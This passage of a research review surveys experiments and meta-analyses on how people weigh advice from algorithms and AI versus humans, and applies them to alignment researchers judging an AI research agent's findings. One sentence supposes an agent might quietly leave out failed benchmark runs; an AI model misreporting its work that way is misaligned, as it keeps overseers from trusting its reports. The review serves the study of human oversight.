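All of these remedies increase reliance on the algorithm, which helps only if the algorithm is better than the alternative. If it is worse, G in the formula above is negative, and every additional user makes the group's forecasts worse. Tight limits on adjustment then do harm, because someone who may move a forecast by only 2 percentiles cannot correct one that is off by 40. Dietvorst and colleagues concede that large adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters know something the model does not. They also suspect that people would refuse a far worse model, even if they could adjust it.

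None of these experiments gave some people a good adviser and others a poor one, so they did not test whether people are less willing to accept a poor model they can adjust. Dietvorst and colleagues used the same good model in all three studies, Gubaydullina and colleagues used a single algorithm that beat nearly any student, and Berger and colleagues' advisers were equally accurate by the end of practice. The results for small allowances are worrying, since people who accept a model because they can adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles are probably not responding to its quality.

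The closest test is Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024). Its 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted the same kind of test scores and chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person. The instructions described both sources as equally accurate. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and 73% when they could change it without limit. This increase is much smaller than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecast instead of the participant's own.

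The quality of the advice varied from student to student, so Sele and Chugunova could check whether people corrected the bad recommendations. People were less likely to change a recommendation with a large error than one with a small error, and they made smaller changes when they did. Overall, their changes made the predictions less accurate.

A likely explanation is that the model makes its largest errors on students whose scores are unusual for their profile. A person reading the same profile would find the model's number plausible and leave it alone, and so make the same large errors. An alignment researcher who reads only the evidence that an AI agent has selected could come to share the agent's errors in the same way.

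Sele and Chugunova also gave participants no feedback during the task, to imitate decisions whose outcomes nobody learns for a long time. Feedback might have taught people where to intervene. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls for experiments that test this kind of learning directly. Without feedback, the freedom to adjust raised participants' confidence in their submitted predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100, but their adjustments made the predictions worse.

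## Lay people who gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's

In Berger and colleagues' study, participants who had not seen either adviser perform gave more weight to advice from forecasting software than to advice from an industry expert. Logg and colleagues had reported the same tendency a year earlier, in experiments where everyone received identical advice and only the label differed. Their participants never saw the adviser's track record, so the results show how people treat an algorithm's advice when they know almost nothing about it except its source.

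### One number under two labels

In Experiment 1A, 202 people guessed the weight of a man in a photograph, read advice that he weighed 163 pounds, and guessed again. Accurate final guesses earned a place in a raffle for $10. Some people read that 163 was the average estimate of people in a past experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such people's estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the "algorithm" averaged 415 earlier guesses.

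In Experiment 1B, people aged 18 to 40 saw a graph of each song's past positions on the Billboard Hot 100 and predicted where ten songs would rank that week. In Experiment 1C, people read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike and saw a photograph of a possible date. They then predicted how attractive and how funny Julia or Mike would find that person, and how much they would enjoy dinner together. The advice was again an average of earlier participants' answers, regardless of its label.

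| Experiment | Task | Participants | Human source named in the label | WOA, algorithm | WOA, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | A man's weight | 202 | Participants in a past experiment | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1B | Song ranks | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 1C | Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people in another study | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2 | A man's weight | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

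The gap between the two labels was 0.12 to 0.16 every time. The effect size in the weight and attraction tasks was modest, at about 0.43, meaning that a random person who saw the algorithm label would give the advice more weight than a random person who saw the human label about 62% of the time. In Experiment 1A, people who saw the algorithm label still moved less than halfway from their first guess to the advice, although the advice was a pound away from the truth. People who saw the human label stopped short of the advice by 0.70 of the distance, and those who saw the algorithm label reduced that shortfall by about a fifth.

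The label also affected participants' confidence. In Experiment 1A, they stated the chance that their estimate was within 10 pounds of the man's weight. The average rose from 71% to 80% when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, and from 71% to 75% when the same advice was labelled as other people's. The extra confidence was justified here because the advice was almost exactly right, but participants could not tell that from the label.

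Older people relied on the algorithm as much as younger people did. Participants who scored higher on a numeracy test gave more weight to the algorithm's advice (a correlation of 0.21) but not to advice from people. That correlation is only just statistically significant. If it is real, it might suggest that technically trained researchers would be especially receptive to algorithmic advice, but the national security professionals in Experiment 4 gave little weight to advice from either source.

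Logg and colleagues also asked people to define an algorithm. Of the 226 who wrote a definition, 42% described mathematics or a calculation and 26% a step-by-step procedure. Participants who trusted "an algorithm" probably had something like this in mind. They may not extend the same trust to a language model that has chosen a research question, run experiments and written several pages of argument about the results, since little of that looks like a calculation.

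### What judgment researchers expected

In Experiment 1D, 119 academic researchers predicted the results of the romantic attraction experiment. Most presumably knew the literature on algorithms well, since the experimenters recruited them through personal requests and the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. They saw the original materials and read an explanation of WOA and of how people usually respond to advice. Accurate predictions improved their chance of a $100 bonus.

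On average, they predicted that advice from people would get 0.14 more weight than advice from an algorithm. In fact, the algorithm's advice got about 0.12 more. Graduate students and senior researchers made similar mistakes, predicting gaps of 0.16 and 0.14.

One reason for the researchers' wrong prediction may be how the 2015 paper has been cited. Logg and colleagues note that Dietvorst and colleagues consistently tied the aversion to seeing the algorithm err, but later papers cite them as showing that people trust humans more than computers in general. The researchers were volunteers and predicted only one experiment, so they might do better on other tasks. Still, a research manager who assumes that colleagues are too sceptical of AI output is making the same kind of guess, and should probably measure their scepticism first.

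### Choosing between advisers

Each participant in Experiments 1A to 1C saw only one label. Studies that found aversion often had people choose between two sources, which might draw attention to whatever an algorithm seems to lack. Experiment 2 therefore repeated the weight task with 154 people, mostly students, and let 52 of them choose whether their advice would come from an algorithm or another participant. Of these 52, 39 (75%) chose the algorithm.

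People who chose the algorithm then gave its advice a weight of 0.52, and those who chose the person gave that person's advice a weight of 0.41. Only 13 people chose the person, so the difference could easily be due to chance. People who chose their adviser did not follow the advice much more closely than people who had no choice.

Experiment 3 used the airline task from 2015 without the practice rounds and feedback. Participants read that experienced transportation analysts had built a sophisticated statistical model, then chose between its estimate and another, which was sometimes their own. They chose before making an estimate or seeing any facts about the state. When the alternative was their own estimate, 34% preferred it to the model's.

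### How the two papers fit together

The 2015 result looks like the opposite of algorithm appreciation mainly because the participants who abandoned the model had seen it make errors. The two papers' results are roughly similar for participants who had not seen errors. In Experiment 3, 66% chose the model over themselves, which is close to the 67% in the 2021 replication of the airline study and somewhat above the 54% in the control group of Study 3b.

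In Study 3b, 58% of the people who had seen both forecasters bet on themselves, as did 46% of the control group, who had seen no errors. Experiment 3 suggests that about 12% would have rejected the model even if the alternative had been a stranger. As a rough estimate, then, 34 of the 58 percentage points of apparent aversion come from a preference for oneself, 12 from seeing errors, and 12 from other causes.

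These numbers come from different samples, so the split is only approximate. If the 34% from Experiment 3 replaces the 46%, participants' preference for their own judgment accounts for 22 points, and the model's errors or differences between the two groups of participants account for the other 24. Either way, this preference explains about as much of the rejection as seeing the model err, or considerably more.

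It can't explain everything, though, because bets on the model also fell in Study 4 of the 2015 paper, where the alternative was to bet on a stranger. Hou and Jung's *Who is the Expert?* (2021) also cites several studies in which people favoured another person's advice over an algorithm's, so they were not choosing between the algorithm and their own opinion.

Logg and colleagues justify leaving out feedback by pointing to forecasts about finance, climate and war, whose accuracy nobody learns for years or decades. Many claims in alignment research are like this. In that respect, a senior researcher is more like the participants in these experiments than like the 2015 forecasters, though the researcher can also look for errors in an agent's code and reasoning.

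### A pool of 314 estimates

In the experiment with 671 people, the advice came either from one person or from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. This made it possible to work out how much weight the advice deserved, which comparing labels does not show. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 when they should have given it almost 1.

The benchmark of almost 1 follows from the formula for the best weight. Suppose that each of n people makes an independent error of the same typical size. The average of their estimates then has an error variance n times smaller than that of one person, and the best weight for another such person to put on that average is

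w = n / (n + 1)

With n = 314, this weight is 0.997. A bias that everybody shares, such as a tendency to underestimate heavy people, does not change it, because the judge has the same bias and can't correct for it. A judge would be right to put only 0.34 on the average if their independent error were about 25 times smaller than a typical participant's, and few people guess body weights that accurately.

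Participants should have given the pooled advice about 0.5 more weight than the single person's, but they gave it only 0.10 more. That 0.10 difference is no larger than the differences in the first three experiments, where both labels described the same average. Participants seem to have responded to the word "algorithm" and hardly at all to the number of people behind the advice. Logg and colleagues conclude that people seemed largely insensitive to the quality of the advice.

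A more charitable reading is that participants did not realise how accurate the algorithm's estimate was likely to be. It was labelled as "based on" 314 people's estimates, with no explanation of how. Participants had to work out that it was an average, and that averaging removes most individual error, which a statistician would probably see at once. On either reading, a team's researchers could give AI analyses more weight than human ones and still give them far too little.

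### Advice that was wrong

The advice in the first experiments was good, so relying on it more tended to improve people's estimates. Those experiments didn't show whether the label would also make people follow bad advice. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) tested this in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, with three experiments in which a total of 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in a photograph of a crowd. The advice was labelled as either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or "the average guess of 5000 other people."

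In the first two experiments the advice was always the correct number. When each person saw only one label, the algorithm label raised the weight on advice (WOA) by 0.11 on easy pictures and by another 0.04 on hard ones. When each person saw both labels, the WOA did not differ reliably between them on easy pictures, and the algorithm label's advantage came from the hard ones.

In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the correct number. Participants got no feedback, so they could recognise bad advice only if the number looked implausible. Bad advice got about 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from people, and more than 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. People therefore penalised the algorithm somewhat more for the same error, in line with the 2015 findings, but even this larger reduction was small for advice that was wrong by 100%.

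People seem to have been worse at telling good advice from bad when the pictures were hard. If the data are coded as Bogert and colleagues describe, the difference between the weight people gave to good advice and to bad advice shrinks by about 0.15 on hard pictures, which would leave almost no difference. People would then rely more on the algorithm when the task is hard, while losing their ability to tell whether it is right. Hard-to-supervise tasks in AI alignment have the same two features, although Bogert and colleagues caution that results may differ between counting and tasks that call for subjective judgment.

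### What the label tells people

The most serious objection to the first experiments is that the two labels carried different information. "An algorithm" suggests a method designed for the task, whereas "another participant" suggests someone who knows no more than the person receiving the advice. Someone could reasonably give the algorithm's advice more weight without preferring machines. The imbalance was explicit in Experiment 3, where the description praised the model and the analysts behind it but not the other participant.

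Sunstein and Reisch (2023), in *Do People Like Algorithms?*, provide some evidence that information about an algorithm affects whether people choose it. People choosing between a human and an algorithm were about equally divided when they knew nothing about either. A very brief account of the data behind the algorithm produced a large shift in its favour. Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *In Praise of Computation*, report that a significant number of people did not change their choice after learning about the algorithm. These were simple choices, so they do not show how far anyone would have moved an estimate.

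Hou and Jung changed how the advisers were described and kept everything else the same. Their participants answered questions such as how many of 100 people would find one painting more creative than another, or how long a line was. After each answer, they saw a suggestion 6 to 9 points away from it and could revise. In the first experiment, the advisers were an AI system and another online worker, both described as having scored higher than most participants in an earlier study. Participants moved 57% of the way toward the AI's suggestions and 45% of the way toward the worker's.

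Participants still rated the AI as more competent than the human, by 15.4 to 12.4 on a scale that runs to 21, when the claims about their past performance were equal. The names may be one reason, since the AI was called something like "Galaxy II Artificial Intelligence System" and the human was identified by an account number.

The second experiment compared an algorithm that combined several online workers' answers with a group of experts who had long experience in art education and creativity. This time people gave the experts' advice more weight, 0.58 against 0.45 for the algorithm's. Like the algorithm in the weight-guessing experiments, this one only combined ordinary people's answers. People preferred this kind of algorithm to the average of their peers but not to experts. Hou and Jung found the same pattern across earlier studies, where people usually preferred a physician or a financial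 expert to an algorithm, and an algorithm to fellow participants. Once Hou and Jung accounted for how competent each adviser seemed, the type of adviser made no measurable difference.

Their experiments were small, however. They recruited 120 people for each, but only 47 and 36 passed the checks for attention and erratic answers. They also changed both descriptions at once, so it is unclear whether the experts' credentials or the algorithm's modest origins mattered more.

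Logg and colleagues accept that people may prefer a human expert to an algorithm. They compared algorithms with peers partly to make the comparison fair, and partly so that they could describe the source of the advice truthfully. For a senior alignment researcher, the usual alternative to an AI agent's analysis is one by an experienced colleague, which is closer to Hou and Jung's second experiment. But people do not always give more weight to advice labelled as an expert's. In Berger and colleagues' study, they gave more weight to software than to an "Industry Expert" before they had seen either make a forecast. That expert was identified only by a job title, while Hou and Jung's experts were described as having years of relevant experience.

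## When people prefer AI across 163 pooled studies

The experiments on advice differ in the task, the human alternative and the measure of reliance, often all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference turns aversion into appreciation. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to test a rule for when people prefer AI.

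Each study compared people's preference for an AI with their preference for a human in a specific setting. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists articles from 2000 to 2022, including the 2015 and 2019 papers on aversion and appreciation. Many of the others have little to do with forecasting and cover service robots, self-driving cars, automated job interviews or computer-written news. A few are working papers. Because the newest articles date from 2022, hardly any participants could have been thinking of a modern language model.

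### Two conditions for preferring AI

According to the rule, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human. Jackson Lu, one of the eight authors, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people see themselves as unique and doubt that AI can grasp their personal situation. For example, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales but are reluctant to let it diagnose skin cancer, even though it does so at least as well as humans.

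The studies covered 93 decision contexts, and coders rated each one for AI's capability and the need for personal treatment. People preferred AI in contexts where it was rated more capable than humans and personal treatment was rated unnecessary, with a pooled d of 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In the other contexts they preferred humans, with a d of −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37).

Here d is the same kind of effect size as for the remedies, and a negative d means people respond less favourably to the AI than to the human. The probability that a random person judging the AI responds more favourably than a random person judging the human is Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 36% when d is −0.50 and 58% when d is 0.27, and it would be 50% if people had no preference.

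These effects can be roughly converted to weight on advice (WOA). In the first weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, a WOA gap of 0.15 corresponded to a d of about 0.43. At that ratio, a d of −0.50 corresponds to a WOA about 0.17 lower for the AI, and a d of 0.27 to one about 0.09 higher. The conversion is loose because many of the pooled studies measured attitudes, not how far people moved towards advice.

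The supplement breaks the results down by the coders' ratings and repeats the analysis in several ways.

| Coders' view of the context | Without 8 outliers | Split at the median ratings | Higher-quality studies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.43 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| AI not more capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.36 | −0.40 | −0.44 |
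| AI not more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | −0.47 | −0.70 | −0.67 |

In every column, people are at least as averse to an AI that seems less capable on impersonal tasks as on personal ones, so an impersonal task does not offset doubts about the AI's ability.

The rule predicts averages much better than it predicts single studies. Without the outliers, the 80% prediction interval for a new study that meets both conditions runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so about one such study in five would find that people preferred the human.

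The ratings also came from coders, who may have seen AI differently from participants in a study published 20 years earlier. If the coders rated AI as capable in a context partly because they liked the idea of using it there, their ratings would predict participants' preferences without explaining them.

### Attitudes, designs and education

Qin and colleagues tested 13 moderators, which are features of a study that might make its effect larger or smaller. The judge's expertise was not one of them. The closest was education, measured as the percentage of a country's adults aged 25 and over with tertiary schooling. Aversion was more pronounced in countries where this percentage was high and in countries with high internet use.

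Countries with many graduates also differ from others in income and the kinds of jobs people do, and the participants in a study there may be students or online workers, so the result doesn't show that educated people are more averse to AI. It is even weaker evidence about someone with 15 years' experience in a particular field.

Appreciation was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour, so a survey of what researchers think of AI agents may overstate how far they will rely on one. Appreciation was also stronger in between-subjects designs, where each participant judges either the AI or the human, than in within-subjects designs, where each participant judges both. Someone who reads an agent's analysis alongside a colleague's is judging both, so experiments that show people only one source may overstate how receptive that person is to AI.

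Some newer experiments do measure the judge's expertise. In the control group of *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people who considered themselves financial experts accepted an AI's advice 38.2% of the time, versus 73.4% for everyone else. When the AI abstained from advising on some questions, the self-described experts' rate rose to 53.3%, while the non-experts' rate fell.

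In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people with more investment expertise moved less towards an AI's advice but rated it higher on moral trust (d = 0.41). This analysis was exploratory, but it shows that attitudes and behaviour can differ within one group of people. Both experiments compare more and less expert people who all received AI advice, so they cannot show whether the experts would have moved further towards a human's advice, or whether they were right to move less towards the AI's.

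### Why the averages differ

Two other meta-analyses report a single average instead of separate averages for each side of a rule. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found an average d of −0.21 for consumers' responses to AI. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found −0.15 for acceptance of AI in place of a human. Li and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work from the better-ranked half of outlets in each field.

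The −0.50 that Qin and colleagues report is far from both figures, but it leaves out the contexts in which people preferred AI. Weighting the four groups in the table above by their number of samples gives an overall average of about −0.20 without the outliers, or −0.26 with them. This rough estimate suggests that the three teams mostly agree on the average.

| | Qin and colleagues | Zehnle and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
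|---|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 442 | 440 | 287 |
| Participants | 82,078 | 76,142 | 119,358 |
| Average d | About −0.2 (estimated) | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Behaviour compared with attitudes | Less favourable to AI | No reliable difference | Less favourable, after adjusting for other factors |
| Same person judges both sources | Less favourable to AI | Less favourable to AI | No difference |

The remaining gap between −0.21 and −0.15 could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap, or to the mix of studies. Participants had money at stake in about 25% of the effect sizes that Li and colleagues collected, but in only 12% of those in Zehnle and colleagues' published analysis output. Li and colleagues estimate that such incentives raise acceptance of AI by 0.36. If that estimate is right, the difference in shares would account for about 0.05 of the 0.06 gap. However, Zehnle and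 colleagues found no reliable effect of incentives in their own data.

This kind of average depends heavily on which experiments researchers ran. Zehnle and colleagues' 95% prediction interval for a new study runs from −1.20 to 0.78, which implies that about a third of new studies would find a preference for AI. Their estimate is −0.80 for transport and −0.12 for business operations and management. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was strongest for robots (−0.83), though from only 13 effect sizes.

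People's preference also depends on who the human alternative is. The average effect size in Zehnle and colleagues' data was −0.27 when the alternative was an expert, as it was in 81% of cases, and 0.01 when it was a non-expert. This fits Hou and Jung's finding that people rank an algorithm above their peers and below experts. Senior alignment researchers' usual alternative is an experienced colleague, so −0.27 is probably a better starting estimate for them than the overall average.

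Aversion has also shrunk. Zehnle and colleagues estimate −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those from 2020 on. For judgments of AI's competence or performance, the recent figure is 0.02, effectively no difference from humans, but for behaviour it is still −0.19. People may have come to think that AI is as good as a human without yet choosing it as often. Researchers also changed what they studied over those years, so the trend may not reflect a change in attitudes.

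Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion is smaller in more realistic studies and is partly an artifact of how researchers study it. But incentives, measures of actual behaviour and field settings each make no reliable difference on their own, and the estimate for field studies is slightly more negative than for other studies.

Li and colleagues ask whether people treat AI as a tool or as an agent. People judge a tool by what it does for them and what it costs, but they judge an agent more like a person, so trust, control and who makes the decision also matter. The team coded each AI system for features related to these two views. Acceptance was higher when the AI seemed more capable than humans (0.475), although only 21 effect sizes involved such a system, and lower when the AI carried out decisions itself instead of giving advice (−0.335).

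An AI research agent is hard to place in this scheme. Running its own studies resembles carrying out decisions, but its conclusions are advice that a researcher can ignore. Zehnle and colleagues' estimates are in the same direction as Li and colleagues', at −0.28 for highly autonomous AI and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. A researcher might therefore be more sceptical of an agent that chose its own experiments than of one that ran the researcher's, even if both produced the same result. Neither team tested this directly, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether participants saw the AI as a tool or an agent.

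### Tasks that seem objective

An earlier and simpler explanation is that people trust algorithms with objective tasks and humans with subjective ones. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann define an objective task as one that involves quantifiable, measurable facts, and a subjective task as one that is open to interpretation and based on opinion or intuition. People considered data analysis very objective and thought algorithms were better at it than expert humans. They thought the opposite about hiring employees.

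Castelo and colleagues ran four online experiments with over 1,400 participants and two field experiments with over 56,000. In one field experiment, they placed Facebook ads for dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. People clicked less often on ads for the algorithm's dating advice than for the human's, but about equally often on the two ads for financial advice. Clicks show interest but are weak evidence of how far people would follow the advice.

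The way a task is described can also change how objective it seems. In Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), more people clicked on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it claimed that quantifiable data is the best way to choose a partner. In another experiment, participants relied more on an algorithm to forecast a stock index if they read that prices depend on numerical indicators than if they read that feelings and intuition drive prices. This difference disappeared when they also read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions.

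The pooled evidence for this explanation is weaker. Zehnle and colleagues estimate −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Qin and colleagues replaced perceived capability with how analytical a task is, they could no longer predict appreciation. Analytical tasks with no need for personal treatment averaged −0.20, which indicates aversion.

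Newer experiments have mixed results. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people rated their preference for human or AI advice on ten topics and favoured AI only on technology and software. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions and found no evidence of aversion. Perceived objectivity probably matters mostly because it affects whether people think the algorithm is competent, and the rule already covers perceived competence.

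### A benchmark score and a safety judgment

Suppose an AI research agent reports a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answered correctly. Producing the score mostly involves running the questions and counting the correct answers. This resembles sorting large datasets, a task where people tend to favour AI according to MIT, and it doesn't involve anyone's personal circumstances. The rule therefore predicts appreciation, with researchers giving the score somewhat more weight than if a colleague had reported it. The rule doesn't cover whether the agent chose a sensible benchmark or left out some failed runs without saying so.

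The same agent might instead conclude that a model is safe to release. Most senior researchers probably do not think an agent is better at this than an experienced colleague. If so, the rule predicts aversion. MIT Sloan's closest example is running an experiment with human participants, a task for which people prefer a human because AI's ability is still unproven. That judgment rests on studies from 2022 or earlier, and opinions of AI's research ability may have changed a great deal since.

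If a researcher came to believe that the agent was better than any colleague, the prediction would depend on whether a safety judgment needs personal treatment, which is unclear under the rule. Lu explains this condition by people's wish to be recognized as individuals, and a model has no such wish. But a researcher might feel that each model needs case-by-case attention that a standard procedure cannot give. In the analysis without outliers, the average is 0.27 if coders consider personal treatment unnecessary and −0.43 if they consider it necessary, so a disputable coding decision would reverse the prediction.

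People in different roles may also see the same output differently. In MIT Sloan's example, a recruiter may regard résumé screening as impersonal, while an applicant may regard it as very personal. Similarly, a manager waiting to release a model and the researcher who must sign off on its safety could disagree about an agent's conclusion. The rule leaves out moral stakes, which might add to the researcher's reluctance. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance of AI for tasks that involve moral judgment (−0.204).

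A safety report usually contains both measurements, such as refusal rates and test scores, and a conclusion. Castelo and colleagues' results suggest that how an agent words the conclusion could affect how much researchers rely on it. "The model refused 98% of harmful requests" sounds like a measurement and "the model is safe" like an opinion, even if the agent bases both on the same 500 prompts. Researchers might accept the first without asking who chose the prompts, although the case for safety depends on that choice.

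## National security professionals who discounted advice

Most participants in the experiments on advice had no professional knowledge of what they were judging. For Experiment 4 of their 2019 paper, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people who had such knowledge from working in US national security. They compared these professionals with 301 online workers, who received the same questions and advice.

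### One weight and three forecasts

A government employee sent the survey to mailing lists on national security, and most of the professionals who answered were US government employees or contractors. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph from the earlier experiments, then estimated the probability of three events. The first was that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016. The second was that a North American country, the EU or an EU member state would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016. The third was that the United Kingdom would invoke Article 50, the treaty clause that starts a country's exit from the EU, before July 2017.

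The experimenters expected the professionals to feel more expert than the online workers on the sanctions and Brexit questions, and both groups to feel equally inexpert on the weight and Tesla questions. Participants earned more raffle entries for more accurate answers. The prize was $10 for the online workers and an iPad for the professionals.

After answering each question, participants saw advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people, then answered again. The human advice on the man's weight was attributed to "another person". For the forecasts, it was described as the average estimate from the Good Judgment Open, a tournament in which thousands of people compete to predict world events.

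### Less weight on every source

The professionals gave advice less weight than the online workers did, whichever label it carried. The effect size was 0.60, so a random online worker would give advice more weight than a random professional about 66% of the time. The professionals moved less than 30% of the way towards the advice, below the usual range in research on advice.

Across both groups, participants gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labelled as coming from people (d = 0.29). The label made more difference to the online workers than to the professionals (F = 5.05, p = .025), but this interaction accounted for about 1% of the variation in how much weight people gave to advice, while the difference between professionals and online workers accounted for about 8%.

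The national security professionals relied less than lay people on advice from both algorithms and people. In their discussion, Logg and colleagues describe experts as "simply less open to taking any advice". Their abstract mentions only the lower reliance on algorithmic advice, as does a summary of a talk by Logg from the organisation NSI, and the experiment is often summarised as showing that experts distrust algorithms. Algorithm aversion in the strict sense would require the professionals to give the algorithm's advice less weight than the human forecasters' advice, and Logg and colleagues do not report such a gap.

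It is also unclear whether the professionals were indifferent to the label. Suppose that online workers put a weight of 0.40 on advice labeled as an algorithm's and 0.30 on advice labeled as people's, and that professionals put weights of 0.20 and 0.15. The algorithm label would raise the weight by a third in both groups, but the analysis would find a smaller effect among the professionals because it compares absolute differences. The sample was also small, since only 61 professionals answered all four questions, about 30 per label. With so few people, a label effect as large as the one among lay people in the weight-guessing experiment would reach statistical significance less than half the time.

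The two groups differed in more than expertise. Of the 70 professionals, 67 were men, compared with about half of the online workers, and the professionals were seven years older on average. These differences probably don't explain much, because gender had no measurable effect on reliance in the first weight-guessing experiment, and neither did age among those who saw the algorithm label. Selection could matter more, because busy officials who volunteer for a survey may not put much effort into revising their answers. Nine of the 70 professionals (13%) left at least one question unanswered, compared with 19 of the 301 online workers (6%).

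Not all the professionals were practised forecasters. Asked how often they made forecasts for their job, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), they averaged 3.7, and the online workers averaged 2.3. Logg and colleagues pooled the four questions in their tests, so the results do not show whether the professionals discounted advice more on sanctions, where they might have had relevant knowledge, than on a stranger's weight.

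Participants who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm is gave less weight to advice from either source (d = 0.29), which may be relevant to technical staff.

### What the discount cost

Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting made the professionals less accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which compares a stated probability with what happened. If q is the probability given to an event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

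(q − x)² + ((1 − q) − (1 − x))² = 2(q − x)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Superforecasters, the best forecasters in an earlier tournament, averaged 0.25 in their first week.

| Event | Advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 cars | 20% | No, it sold 76,230 | 0.08 |
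| Sanctions over a cyber attack or espionage | 12% | Yes, on 29 December 2016 | 1.55 |
| UK invokes Article 50 | 54% | Yes, on 29 March 2017 | 0.42 |

The advice on sanctions was badly wrong, and it dominates the average. Someone who adopted all three pieces of advice would have scored 0.68, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

This does not mean that 12% was a poor forecast when the tournament made it. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is

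2p(1 − p) + 2(p − q)²

The first term is luck that no forecaster can remove, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If sanctions really had a 12% chance, the forecast was perfect and its expected score was 0.21, but it would still score 1.55 if sanctions happened. The good score on Tesla was also partly luck, since the company fell only 3,770 cars short. Three events are far too few to tell whether a forecaster is skilled or lucky.

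When the advice was labeled as human, professionals and online workers were about equally accurate. When it was labeled as algorithmic, the online workers were more accurate (p < .001). Logg and colleagues attribute this to the professionals' heavy discounting, but that explanation is doubtful because following the advice could make forecasts worse. Someone who started at 50% on all three questions would have an average score of 0.50. Moving 0.2 of the way to the advice would worsen that score to 0.51, and moving 0.5 of the way would worsen it to 0.55. Relying more on the advice would have helped only people whose first forecasts had errors that the advice corrected, such as those who were confident that Tesla would reach its target.

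The label had no significant effect on accuracy averaged across the two groups (p = .76), although its effect differed between them (p = .04). This suggests that the professionals were less accurate under the algorithm label than under the human one. But people who barely change their forecasts under either label can't lose much accuracy because of the label. Part of the gap may therefore come from chance differences in the professionals' first forecasts, which the analysis did not adjust for.

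Discounting advice more clearly hurt accuracy in estimating the man's weight, where the advice was off by one pound and the professionals had no special knowledge. The Brier scores do not include the weight estimates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these professionals took less advice, but weak evidence that this made their forecasts of world events worse.

### Attorneys who ignored their partners

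Experts also discount advice from other experts. In *Predicting Civil Jury Verdicts* (Jacobson, Dobbs‐Marsh and colleagues, 2011), pairs of experienced trial attorneys and pairs of law students estimated the sums that juries had awarded in real lawsuits. Both groups gave their partner's estimate too little weight, and the attorneys gave it less than the students did. Because the advice came from people, distrust of algorithms cannot explain the result.

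*A second opinion can be helpful … or not* (Mathie, 2016) covers lawyers preparing for mediation. The six cases had gone to trial in California and ended in verdicts between $35,000 and $4.25 million. On average, attorneys moved 20% of the way towards their partner's estimate, and students moved a third of the way. But 53% of the attorneys ignored their partner's estimate entirely, and only 5.5% moved halfway.

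The attorneys had some reason for confidence. For a verdict of $100,000, a typical attorney's error would give an estimate as low as $41,000 or as high as $244,000, compared with $15,000 or $670,000 for a student. But each attorney's partner was another experienced attorney. If their errors were independent, the formula for the best weight implies that moving 20% of the way toward the partner's estimate is right only for someone whose errors have half the spread of the partner's. That can be true of at most one member of a pair.

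The attorneys also had more to gain from averaging. They underestimated the verdict 63% of the time, and the students 87%. If partners' errors are independent, two attorneys' estimates fall on opposite sides of the verdict about 47% of the time, and two students' estimates only about 23%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when averaged, but the average of two low estimates is still too low.

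Still, the attorneys used the advice they did take quite well. Seeing the partner's estimate reduced their typical error by about 18%, compared with about 12% for the students, on the ratio scale implied by the study's figures. According to Mathie, the researchers concluded that attorneys were better at telling accurate estimates from inaccurate ones. A simple average would have reduced their error further, and pairs of attorneys who had to agree on a joint estimate did about as well as that average.

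### Knowledge of baseball and years in IT

The oldest experiment on expertise and decision rules is Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*. They used a questionnaire to measure how much participants knew about baseball, the subject of the task. People who knew more used the rule less and did worse. Because the advice came from a rule, this result is closer to algorithm aversion than Logg and colleagues' result is, but the experiment had no equally good human adviser for comparison. Scoring well on a baseball questionnaire is also very different from having a career in the subject.

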